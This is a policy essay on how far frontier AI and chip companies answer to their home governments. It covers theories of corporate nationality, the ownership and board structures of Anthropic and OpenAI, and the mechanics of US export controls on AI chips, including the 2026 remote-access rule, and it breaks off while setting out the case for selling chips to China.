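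Companies in some countries have closer ties to their governments than companies in others. Vernon's last book, *In the Hurricane's Eye* (1998), argued that European and Japanese companies had public responsibilities beyond profit, and so carried "the shadow of their home governments" with them, in Eden's summary. New multinationals from other Asian countries were also close to their governments, and Vernon worried that those governments would use them to extend their power abroad. He saw American companies as more independent.

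The biggest weakness of this account is that it can equate national ownership with national power. A government can spend only the profits it collects in tax, and multinationals are hard to tax. Kobrin reported that corporate taxes had fallen as a share of all tax revenue, partly for this reason. Starrs's figures are therefore good evidence that Americans gain from American companies, but weaker evidence that Washington can use those companies against another state.

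### States that control the hubs

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) shifted attention from companies to the networks that connect them. As many of these networks grow, most of their traffic comes to pass through a few hubs. For example, a bank gets more value from a messaging system that many other banks already use, so newcomers tend to join the largest system and make it larger. Businesses create such hubs to save money or gain customers, but a state with authority over a hub can use it for political ends.

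A state can do this in two ways. It can collect information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch many. It can also stop an adversary from using the hub or penalize it for doing so, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Their main financial example is SWIFT, a cooperative through which banks send one another payment instructions. A group of European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that the bank now called Citibank was developing. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. In 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries sent over 6.5 billion messages a year through it.

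After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for payments linked to terrorism. It could demand the records under American law because SWIFT stored them at a data center in Virginia. The program was secret until newspapers revealed it in 2006. SWIFT became a chokepoint for Iran in 2012, when the European Union, under American pressure, made it disconnect Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions. Those banks could no longer send or receive ordinary international payment instructions.

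According to Farrell and Newman, a state can use a hub in these ways only if it has legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to use that authority. In their internet example, the United States could make American companies hand over data, but it had no institutions for ordering them to cut other countries off. With SWIFT, they expected the United States and its allies to be able to do both as long as they agreed. The United States may need less agreement. It left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored sanctions despite European protests, and SWIFT again suspended Iranian banks.

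SWIFT was neither American nor founded to serve a government. A company at a hub may therefore serve a foreign state as well as its home state, or instead of it. US restrictions on the Dutch company ASML's sales to China are a similar case in AI. Developers that run models on their own servers can also be hubs, so a state that can command such a developer could read what its customers ask and cut off their access. Open-weight models give a state neither power over people who run them on their own computers.

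Farrell and Newman argue that hubs are hard to displace in the short to medium term, except in markets where many suppliers sell goods without a shared network. They were arguing against political scientists such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who thought globalization would produce many hubs and make countries depend on one another. A state that cut others off would then also hurt itself, and its victims could go elsewhere. Even when a hub is hard to displace, states that fear it have good reason to build around it. Before the First World War, Britain planned to use its near monopoly on international communications against its enemies, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

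### Technology firms as powers in their own right

Ian Bremmer, the founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies had become geopolitical actors that set the rules in digital spaces governments struggle to control. After rioters attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, several of these companies acted without orders from a court or regulator. Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google stopped carrying Parler, a social network popular with his supporters.

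Bremmer expected companies to use this power in different ways. Some want to sell everywhere and stay out of national rivalries. Others, which he calls national champions, align themselves with a government. A third group is led by people who expect technology to take over some of the work of states. In 2009, Kobrin had already described multinationals as a source of private authority because they were making decisions that governments had once made.

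SpaceX's Starlink satellites kept Ukrainian forces online after Russia invaded in 2022. Later that year, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused a Ukrainian request to extend the service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

Stephen Walt, a Harvard scholar of international relations, answered Bremmer in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021). Walt argued that states would remain the main powers because companies have no armies or police and must work under laws that governments make and enforce. The political scientist Samuel Huntington, whom Kobrin cites, had made a related argument in 1973 that the growth of international companies can strengthen governments, because the companies need access to territory and governments control that access.

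Huntington's point applies more strongly to AI than to social networks. A frontier AI firm cannot hide the data centers it uses from their host governments, which can refuse permits, cut off the power or seize the buildings. But a government that relies on a firm's models may hurt itself by punishing the firm. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models tests how far a company can refuse its home government and how much refusing harms the company.

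In *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), Bremmer revised the argument, describing a growing fusion of technology companies' power with state power in the United States. Such a fusion makes corporate independence harder to detect, because when a company and its government want the same thing, an outsider may not be able to tell which one persuaded the other.

### What each account predicts

The accounts are easiest to tell apart when obeying its home government would cost a firm a lot of money. For example, the government might order a frontier AI firm to leave a large foreign market, and the firm might expect to lose billions of dollars. Most of these writers never discussed such a firm, so the predictions below extend their reasoning to a new case.

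| Account | What the firm does | What the government can achieve | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms outgrow states (Reich, and Vernon in 1993) | Moves sales, staff or research to a country that allows the business | Little outside its own territory | The firm gives up the market although it could move |
| Firms stay rooted at home (Gilpin; Doremus and colleagues; Starrs) | Lobbies for softer terms, then obeys and stays | A great deal, unless other governments resist together | The firm moves its headquarters and main research abroad to escape the order |
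| States control the hubs (Farrell and Newman) | Obeys any state with enough legal power over it, whether or not that is its home state | A great deal at first, but less as customers find substitutes | Customers replace the firm quickly, or the firm ignores the order without penalty |
| Technology firms are powers in their own right (Bremmer) | Bargains with the government and sometimes refuses | Mostly what the firm agrees to | The government forces the firm to obey at little cost to itself |

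## Who owns and pays the frontier AI firms?

If a government ordered a frontier AI firm to leave a large market, the firm's shareholders, many of whom live in other countries, would bear much of the loss. Company filings partly show who these shareholders are and where the firms' revenue comes from.

### Shareholders and customers of the listed companies

Nvidia, Microsoft, TSMC and Google's parent company, Alphabet, trade on American exchanges. Their filings do not break down shareholders by nationality. American rules generally require investors to disclose a stake once it passes 5%, and the investors above that level are mostly American fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, which invest for millions of clients. Foreign states own smaller stakes. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, owns a little over 1% each of Nvidia and Microsoft.

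Investors outside Taiwan own more than 70% of TSMC's shares, while Taiwan's government owns about 6% through its National Development Fund. Other investors own most of Alphabet, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have just over half the votes because their shares carry ten votes each.

Foreign customers matter to all these companies. The table's figures for listed companies come from their annual reports for the years shown.

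| Company | Revenue from abroad | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 53% from outside the United States | Year to January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 49% from outside the United States | Year to June 2025 |
| Alphabet | 51% from outside the United States | 2024 |
| TSMC | About 70% from North America alone | 2024 |
| Anthropic | About a third from outside the United States | 2025 |

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a report on the company's draft filing by the Chinese financial website 东方财富网. OpenAI has users around the world, but it has published much less than Anthropic has about where its revenue comes from.

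These percentages are only roughly comparable. TSMC sorts sales by where its customers are headquartered, so a chip it makes for Nvidia counts as a sale to North America even if the chip never leaves Asia. Nvidia sorted its sales in that period by billing address, so if a Taiwanese server maker bought the same chip for an American data center, Nvidia could count the sale as Taiwanese.

Staff and factories are less spread out than sales. In June 2025, about 125,000 of Microsoft's 228,000 employees (55%) worked in the United States. TSMC has factories in the United States, Japan and China, but most of its employees and its most advanced production are in Taiwan.

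### Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The day before it set the price, it planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It then offered 980 million at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). About 956 million were new shares, which raised some $79 billion for the company before fees.

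Anthropic's largest disclosed outside owners are two American competitors, Amazon and Google. After the IPO, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google held 13.4% (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, 2026). Neither stake carries votes. Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into more shares under certain conditions, which would raise its stake to 23.6% if fully converted. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, TSMC and several other chip companies bought a further $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the IPO price. TSMC is the only non-American buyer that Lichtenberg names.

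Foreign governments have invested too. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is one of Anthropic's largest investors and plans to stay invested, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). Two Gulf state investors, Abu Dhabi's MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority, joined earlier private funding rounds.

Much of the money Anthropic raises and earns goes back to its investors. By Lichtenberg's count, Amazon and Google have invested about $51 billion in total. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses all the computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services and keep a fee. These sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warned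 investors that these partners could put their own need for compute first and learn things that help their competing models.

Anthropic's total commitments are far larger, at about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. The payments are spread over many years and the company expects to grow, but it can afford them only if it does. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, which cost more than long-term ones, and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

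A government order that cut off a large group of customers would therefore reduce Anthropic's revenue but not its minimum payments. Amazon's and Google's shareholders, including those abroad, would also bear some of the loss. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that circular financing deals of this kind may concentrate the AI market further, and that a government could lose some of its power over an AI provider that became too big to fail.

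### OpenAI's owners

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later raised money through a commercial subsidiary. In October 2025, it turned that subsidiary into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. Funding rounds since then have reduced these percentages.

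Foreign money is more visible at OpenAI than at Microsoft or Nvidia. Japan's SoftBank owned about 11% of the company at the end of 2025, and MGX is also a shareholder. Neither can appoint a majority of the board, because that power belongs to the foundation.

### What directors owe shareholders

Anthropic, OpenAI Group, Nvidia and Alphabet are Delaware corporations, while Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State and TSMC in Taiwan. Delaware law requires directors to inform themselves properly before making decisions (the duty of care) and to act in good faith for the company and its stockholders rather than for themselves (the duty of loyalty). Directors owe these duties to all stockholders, wherever they live.

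Judges rarely overturn an honest and informed business decision. Directors can therefore turn down sales to a hostile state's army if they think refusing protects the company's reputation or long-term value. They have less freedom to openly put another purpose above the stockholders' interests. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a plan that the controlling shareholders of the classified-advertising site Craigslist had adopted to protect its community-minded culture. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company could not use such a plan to defend a purpose that did not aim to increase the company's value for stockholders.

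Directors' duty to shareholders does not allow them to disobey a valid government order. Delaware judges treat knowingly making a company break the law as disloyal, even when breaking it would be profitable. Directors can lobby against an export restriction or challenge it in court, but they cannot ignore it, even if most of their shareholders are foreign.

Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to consider goals other than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A board with this duty could give up revenue for safety without having to show that the decision would eventually pay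 off financially.

Outsiders can do little to enforce the balance. Under the Delaware statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, about 24,000 shares would be enough. GIC could sue if it held that many, but a foreign user who lost access to Anthropic's models could not, and neither could the US government unless it bought shares.

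### Who holds power at Anthropic and OpenAI

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent trust, chooses most of Anthropic's board and can remove the directors it has chosen. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic wants them to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust's special shares carry no right to profits and no vote on most other stockholder matters.

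The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so they can choose the remaining directors. Foreign funds could not outvote them on those matters even if they bought every ordinary share on the market.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company largely as they wish until enough of them leave, after which the trust would take over. If so, an outsider trying to influence Anthropic today would have more reason to persuade its founders than its trustees.

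The OpenAI Foundation's power over its company is more direct, because it can appoint and remove all of OpenAI Group's directors. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, so the foundation was not much of an outside check. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, negotiated conditions before they let the restructuring go ahead. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. The two states' authority comes from charity law, not from owning shares.

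Several states own shares in these companies, including Taiwan in TSMC, Norway in Nvidia and Microsoft, Singapore in Anthropic and Abu Dhabi in OpenAI. Directors owe these states the same duties they owe any other stockholder, but they don't have to put a state's national interests first because it owns shares. If Washington took shares in AI firms, as some have proposed, it would gain a stockholder's rights too. For now, it relies mainly on its powers as a regulator and customer.

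### What Anthropic tells investors about governments

Anthropic told investors that it might lose material revenue because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models and the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company also warned of damage to its reputation among customers, partners, employees and investors, whatever the final outcome. The commercial harm could therefore exceed the value of the lost government contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, also lists possible nationalization among the S-1's political risks.

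*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's warning in its filing that, after the June 2026 export restrictions on two of its models, new restrictions could last longer or cover more models. Anthropic also warned that Washington could limit the company's business with customers linked to China, that Beijing could respond by restricting American models, and that a conflict over Taiwan could disrupt the company's chip supply for years. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has also restricted the sharing of certain data with investors in China, as well as with suppliers and employees there.

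Companies have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of, so listing a risk factor does not mean they expect it to happen. But the federal ban and the June restrictions had already happened when Anthropic listed them.

### The Transnationality Index

Economists at the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development designed the Transnationality Index to measure how much of a company's activity takes place outside its home country. It is the average of three percentages:

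TNI = (foreign assets ÷ total assets + foreign sales ÷ total sales + foreign employees ÷ total employees) ÷ 3 × 100

On a scale from 0 for a company that does everything at home to 100 for one that does everything abroad, the world's 100 largest multinationals, ranked by foreign assets, averaged 52.6 in 2001. Companies from small countries often score highest, partly because they have few customers at home.

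The calculation below uses Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2024. Nvidia has since published two more annual reports, and its annual sales have more than tripled, so the result illustrates the method and is not a current score.

| Part of the index | Nvidia's figures | Foreign share | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $1.32 billion of $3.91 billion in property and equipment | 33.7% | Approximate, because property and equipment were only 6% of total assets |
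| Sales | $33.96 billion of $60.92 billion | 55.7% | Exact by billing address, but approximate by final customer |
| Employees | About 29,600 in 36 countries | 50% | An assumption, because the report did not give a US total |

The average of the three gives Nvidia an index of 46.5. If 40% of its employees worked abroad, the index would be 43.1, and if 60% did, it would be 49.8. Billing addresses create at least as much uncertainty. Customers billed in Taiwan accounted for 22% of sales, and many of them build servers for American cloud companies. If all those servers had gone to the United States, the foreign share of sales would be 33.7% and the index about 39. Under any of these assumptions, Nvidia had substantial foreign business and a large base at home.

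Averaging can hide uneven scores. TSMC sells mostly to foreign customers but manufactures mostly in Taiwan, so it could get a middling score much like Nvidia's. That score would greatly understate how much TSMC would lose from a blockade of Taiwan.

The index also leaves out ownership and legal authority. A company's score stays the same if its shares pass from American pension funds to Gulf governments, or if its home government starts requiring a license for every export. Nvidia reported earning more than half its revenue outside the United States, but it needs the U.S. government's permission for restricted sales to China.

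Only about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from abroad, so it would score low on foreign sales. But when Washington restricted foreign access to two of its models in June 2026, American customers lost access to them too. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, wrote that the problem for investors is that the government can shut the company down.

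## How do export controls on AI chips work?

The US government's power to stop Nvidia from selling a chip in China comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the president control exports of commercial goods, software and technology with military uses, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of these controls. The Act has no expiry date. The previous law expired in 2001, and for 17 years presidents kept its regulations in force mostly by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year.

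Congress exempted BIS from many of the procedures that bind other American regulators. BIS can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it, and companies cannot challenge it in court on the usual grounds. A company that breaks the rules may face a civil fine of twice the value of the sale, and a person who breaks them willfully can go to prison for up to 20 years.

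### The steps to a license

Suppose TSMC makes an H100 in Taiwan and a server builder in Malaysia wants to sell it to a company in Shenzhen. The builder has to work out whether American export law applies, even though the chip has never been in the United States. That law applies to goods made in the United States wherever they go, and to foreign products if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value, usually 25%.

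The H100 falls under a broader provision, the foreign direct product rule. It covers certain foreign-made items if they were made with particular American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with American technology. TSMC's factories use machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and most chip designers use American software, so nearly every advanced AI chip meets the condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security used a version of the rule in 2020 to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei, and its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) expanded the rule again.

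American officials apply similar reasoning to chips that Chinese companies design. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* explains that BIS believed Huawei or its suppliers had probably broken US rules in developing or producing the chips.

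Once the server builder knows that American law applies, it looks for the H100 on the Commerce Control List, the government's catalog of restricted items. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. These entries, together with a chart of countries, show that a sale to Shenzhen needs a license.

The builder must also check who is buying the chip and what they plan to do with it. Selling even ordinary goods to a company on the Entity List may require a license. Officials from five departments (Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and Treasury) can add a company to the list by majority vote but need a unanimous vote to remove one. In practice, a majority may not be enough to add a company. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that four agencies had wanted to blacklist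 Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, but that Commerce, which was in charge, had not done so. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws.

If no exception applies, the builder asks BIS for a license, and BIS consults the Defense, Energy and State Departments. The review policy depends on the item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they start without a presumed answer.

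BIS can also act without a general rule by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, notifying it that it needs a license for specific exports. Nvidia received one in August 2022 for its A100 and H100 chips, about six weeks before the first general rule on AI chips.

### How officials measure a chip

A rule that named particular products would be out of date as soon as Nvidia released a new one. BIS instead uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

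TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Training and running AI models consists largely of these operations. The formula contains a 2 because engineers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. If a chip's speed is already counted that way, it doesn't need to be doubled, only multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits used to store each number.

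Nvidia advertises the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that speed applies only when the chip can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros. BIS counts the speed without this shortcut, about 989 trillion operations a second. The H100's TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or 15,824.

Multiplying by bit length stops a chipmaker from getting a lower score by quoting its speed in a different number format. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly twice its 16-bit rate. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, which differs slightly from the 16-bit result because of rounding. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368.

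TPP alone would leave an easy way around the controls. A company could sell several small chips, each just below the limit, for the customer to combine. BIS therefore also measures how much performance a chipmaker fits into a given area of silicon:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The applicable area covers the chip's logic circuits made with advanced manufacturing processes. The H100's die is 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,824 ÷ 814, or 19.4. The H20's die is the same size, but its density is 2.9.

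The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the current thresholds. A data center chip is in the most restricted category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A lower category covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

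The H20 fell outside both categories because its TPP was 1.3% below 2,400 and its density was below 3.2. The table shows how two rounds of rules applied to the H20 and three other Nvidia chips sold to China. Link speed is how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
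| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | License needed | License needed |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | License needed | License needed |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | Below the link limit | License needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Below the TPP limit | Below the limits |

TPP is a better guide to how useful a chip is for training a model than for running a finished one. A language model produces text in small pieces, and for each piece the chip has to read much of the model from memory, so memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. The H20 can read about 4 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100, which makes it more useful for running models than its TPP suggests. In April 2025, BIS sent Nvidia another is-informed letter, requiring a license for the H20 and for other chips with similar memory or link speeds. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's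 Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the requirement led to a multibillion-dollar inventory charge.

### What each rule was meant to fix

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed its first general controls on AI chips. They covered advanced chips, computers containing those chips and some items for making semiconductors, according to the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). A chip needed a license for China only if it reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 just met both conditions.

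Nvidia responded by selling the H800, which had the H100's processing power but slower links between chips. Slower links make it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, but engineers can partly make up for this with better software. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which were legal to export when Nvidia introduced the chip.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed condition and added one for performance density. It also exempted many consumer chips and began requiring exporters to give notice of some sales of chips just below the main limit, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A Chinese company could avoid the controls by receiving chips at a subsidiary abroad. From November 17, 2023, exporters therefore needed a license to send controlled chips anywhere in the world if the customer's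 headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

Foreign companies with no Chinese parent could still buy chips and resell them or rent them out. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule, which would have controlled the worldwide supply of AI chips. It also covered the weights of some closed AI models. Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025) compared it to the Allied powers' rationing system in the First World War.

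The diffusion rule divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners had almost unrestricted access, while China, Russia, Iran and other arms-embargoed countries had none. The remaining countries, more than 100 including the UAE, each faced a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Smaller orders could be exempt from the caps under a license exception. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the exception allowed a single customer in an eligible country to receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, which is about 1,700 H100s.

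The diffusion rule allowed large American cloud companies to apply for a general authorization to build data centers in middle-tier countries without being subject to the caps. Authorized companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The rule would have let these companies keep selling abroad while giving the US government some influence over where they built.

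Chip factories were another gap in the controls. In 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, which could not legally supply Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries and chip-packaging companies must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they have specific grounds for thinking otherwise. One ground was that the government had approved the designer. Another was that a trusted company had packaged the chip and confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

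Companies were due to start complying with the diffusion rule on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied. BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026, confirming that the headquarters test remained in force worldwide, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But the guidance did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

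The administration had meanwhile loosened controls on direct sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. To qualify, a chip needed a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 still needs a license because its TPP, about the same as the H100's, is more than three times the 4,800 licensing threshold. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, remained under the presumption of denial.

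The easier review applied only to chips exported from the United States, although TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* links this condition to a 25% tariff on the chips when they enter the United States, which gives the US government a share of the sales.

### Renting a chip abroad

None of these rules required a license for renting computing power. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export meant sending someone goods, software or technology, and a customer who used a remote computer without downloading controlled software or technology received none of these. A Chinese company that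 could not import an H100 could therefore run its programs on one in Malaysia.

Megaspeed filled Southeast Asian data centers with Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars and rented them to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. For a company training a model, renting chips abroad can be almost as good as owning them, so restrictions on shipping chips to China could be much less effective even without smuggling.

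In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce direct authority over such rentals. In November, without waiting for a new law, BIS used its existing authority over chips to regulate what foreign data centers do with them.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed the new rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on November 19. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center if it knows the center will provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the center will do so, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by not asking questions. Officials review applications case by case.

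"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. The H100s would fit in about 95 standard servers and draw roughly one megawatt. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look especially closely at data centers able to power more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips, so the new limit covers much smaller operations. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would be 2.7 times the limit.

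A data center company cannot avoid the limit by dividing a cluster between buildings, because BIS adds together data centers that share work and data over a network as a single system. A Chinese company could still try to rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but better for running finished models, since each site can serve its own users. The size limit may therefore restrict training models more than running them.

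The license requirement also applies if a data center changes how it uses the chips after they arrive. Suppose a Thai company buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The company would need an American license, although no chip would cross a border. It would need one even if it had bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export. The requirement also covers chips inside a foreign-made server, because BIS does not apply its usual allowance for small amounts of American content.

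Data centers that were already selling significant computing power to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. The Bureau of Industry and Security says those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which matters to any operator that will need new chips.

The rule also now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers especially likely to be used to divert chips to China. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that if a country tolerates evasion, it might respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on that country's companies.

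American operators are exempt from the five-country requirement. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in Malaysia without this license as long as the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian company needs the license, and so does a Japanese company building in Malaysia, even though it could receive the same chips in Japan without a country-based license. American operators in Malaysia are still subject to the customer restriction if they want to provide Chinese customers with more than 12 million TPP.

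The rule also has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS says these systems do not pose the same security threat. But the chips that run a recommender can also train a language model, so an operator using the exception has to know what its customer is doing with them. It may have to inspect the customer's work or accept the customer's description of it.

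BIS narrowed the ways a chip factory can overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip. The options now depend on where the chip's designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. This makes it harder for a Chinese-owned designer to order advanced chips from TSMC through a company in another country.

BIS formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its national caps and its controls on model weights. It kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so American export controls still apply to those made in foreign factories.

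The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually writes such rules and then asks other departments for comments. But its announcement of this rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it and directing its release. According to TechSpot, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told *The Wall Street Journal* that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted to the end. Commerce has not confirmed that reading, but Bessent's public complaints about Megaspeed support it. A company seeking a license may therefore have to deal with departments that disagree about how much it should sell.

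BIS still has not declared that renting out computing power is itself an export. The license requirement applies when a chip is shipped abroad, or resold or put to a new use there, and the customer's nationality determines whether the operator needs a license. A Chinese company renting chips that have never left the United States therefore appears to fall outside the new control. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its 2009 position without fully reversing it. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "significant but contestable". Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, but must comply in the meantime.

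## Should the United States sell AI chips to China?

Since January 2026, American officials have been able to approve or refuse each sale of H200 chips to a Chinese company. Most people who disagree over how many sales to approve want to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. They disagree about whether buying American chips makes a Chinese company a dependent customer or a stronger competitor.

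### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, was the best-known advocate of selling AI chips to China. Most AI developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia has been building for about twenty years. Programs written for CUDA need extra work before they run on Huawei's chips, so developers who have used it for years have a reason to keep buying from Nvidia. Huang often said that about half of the world's AI researchers were Chinese. He argued that if they could not buy Nvidia's chips, they would write software for Huawei's, and other countries might later adopt both the software and the chips.

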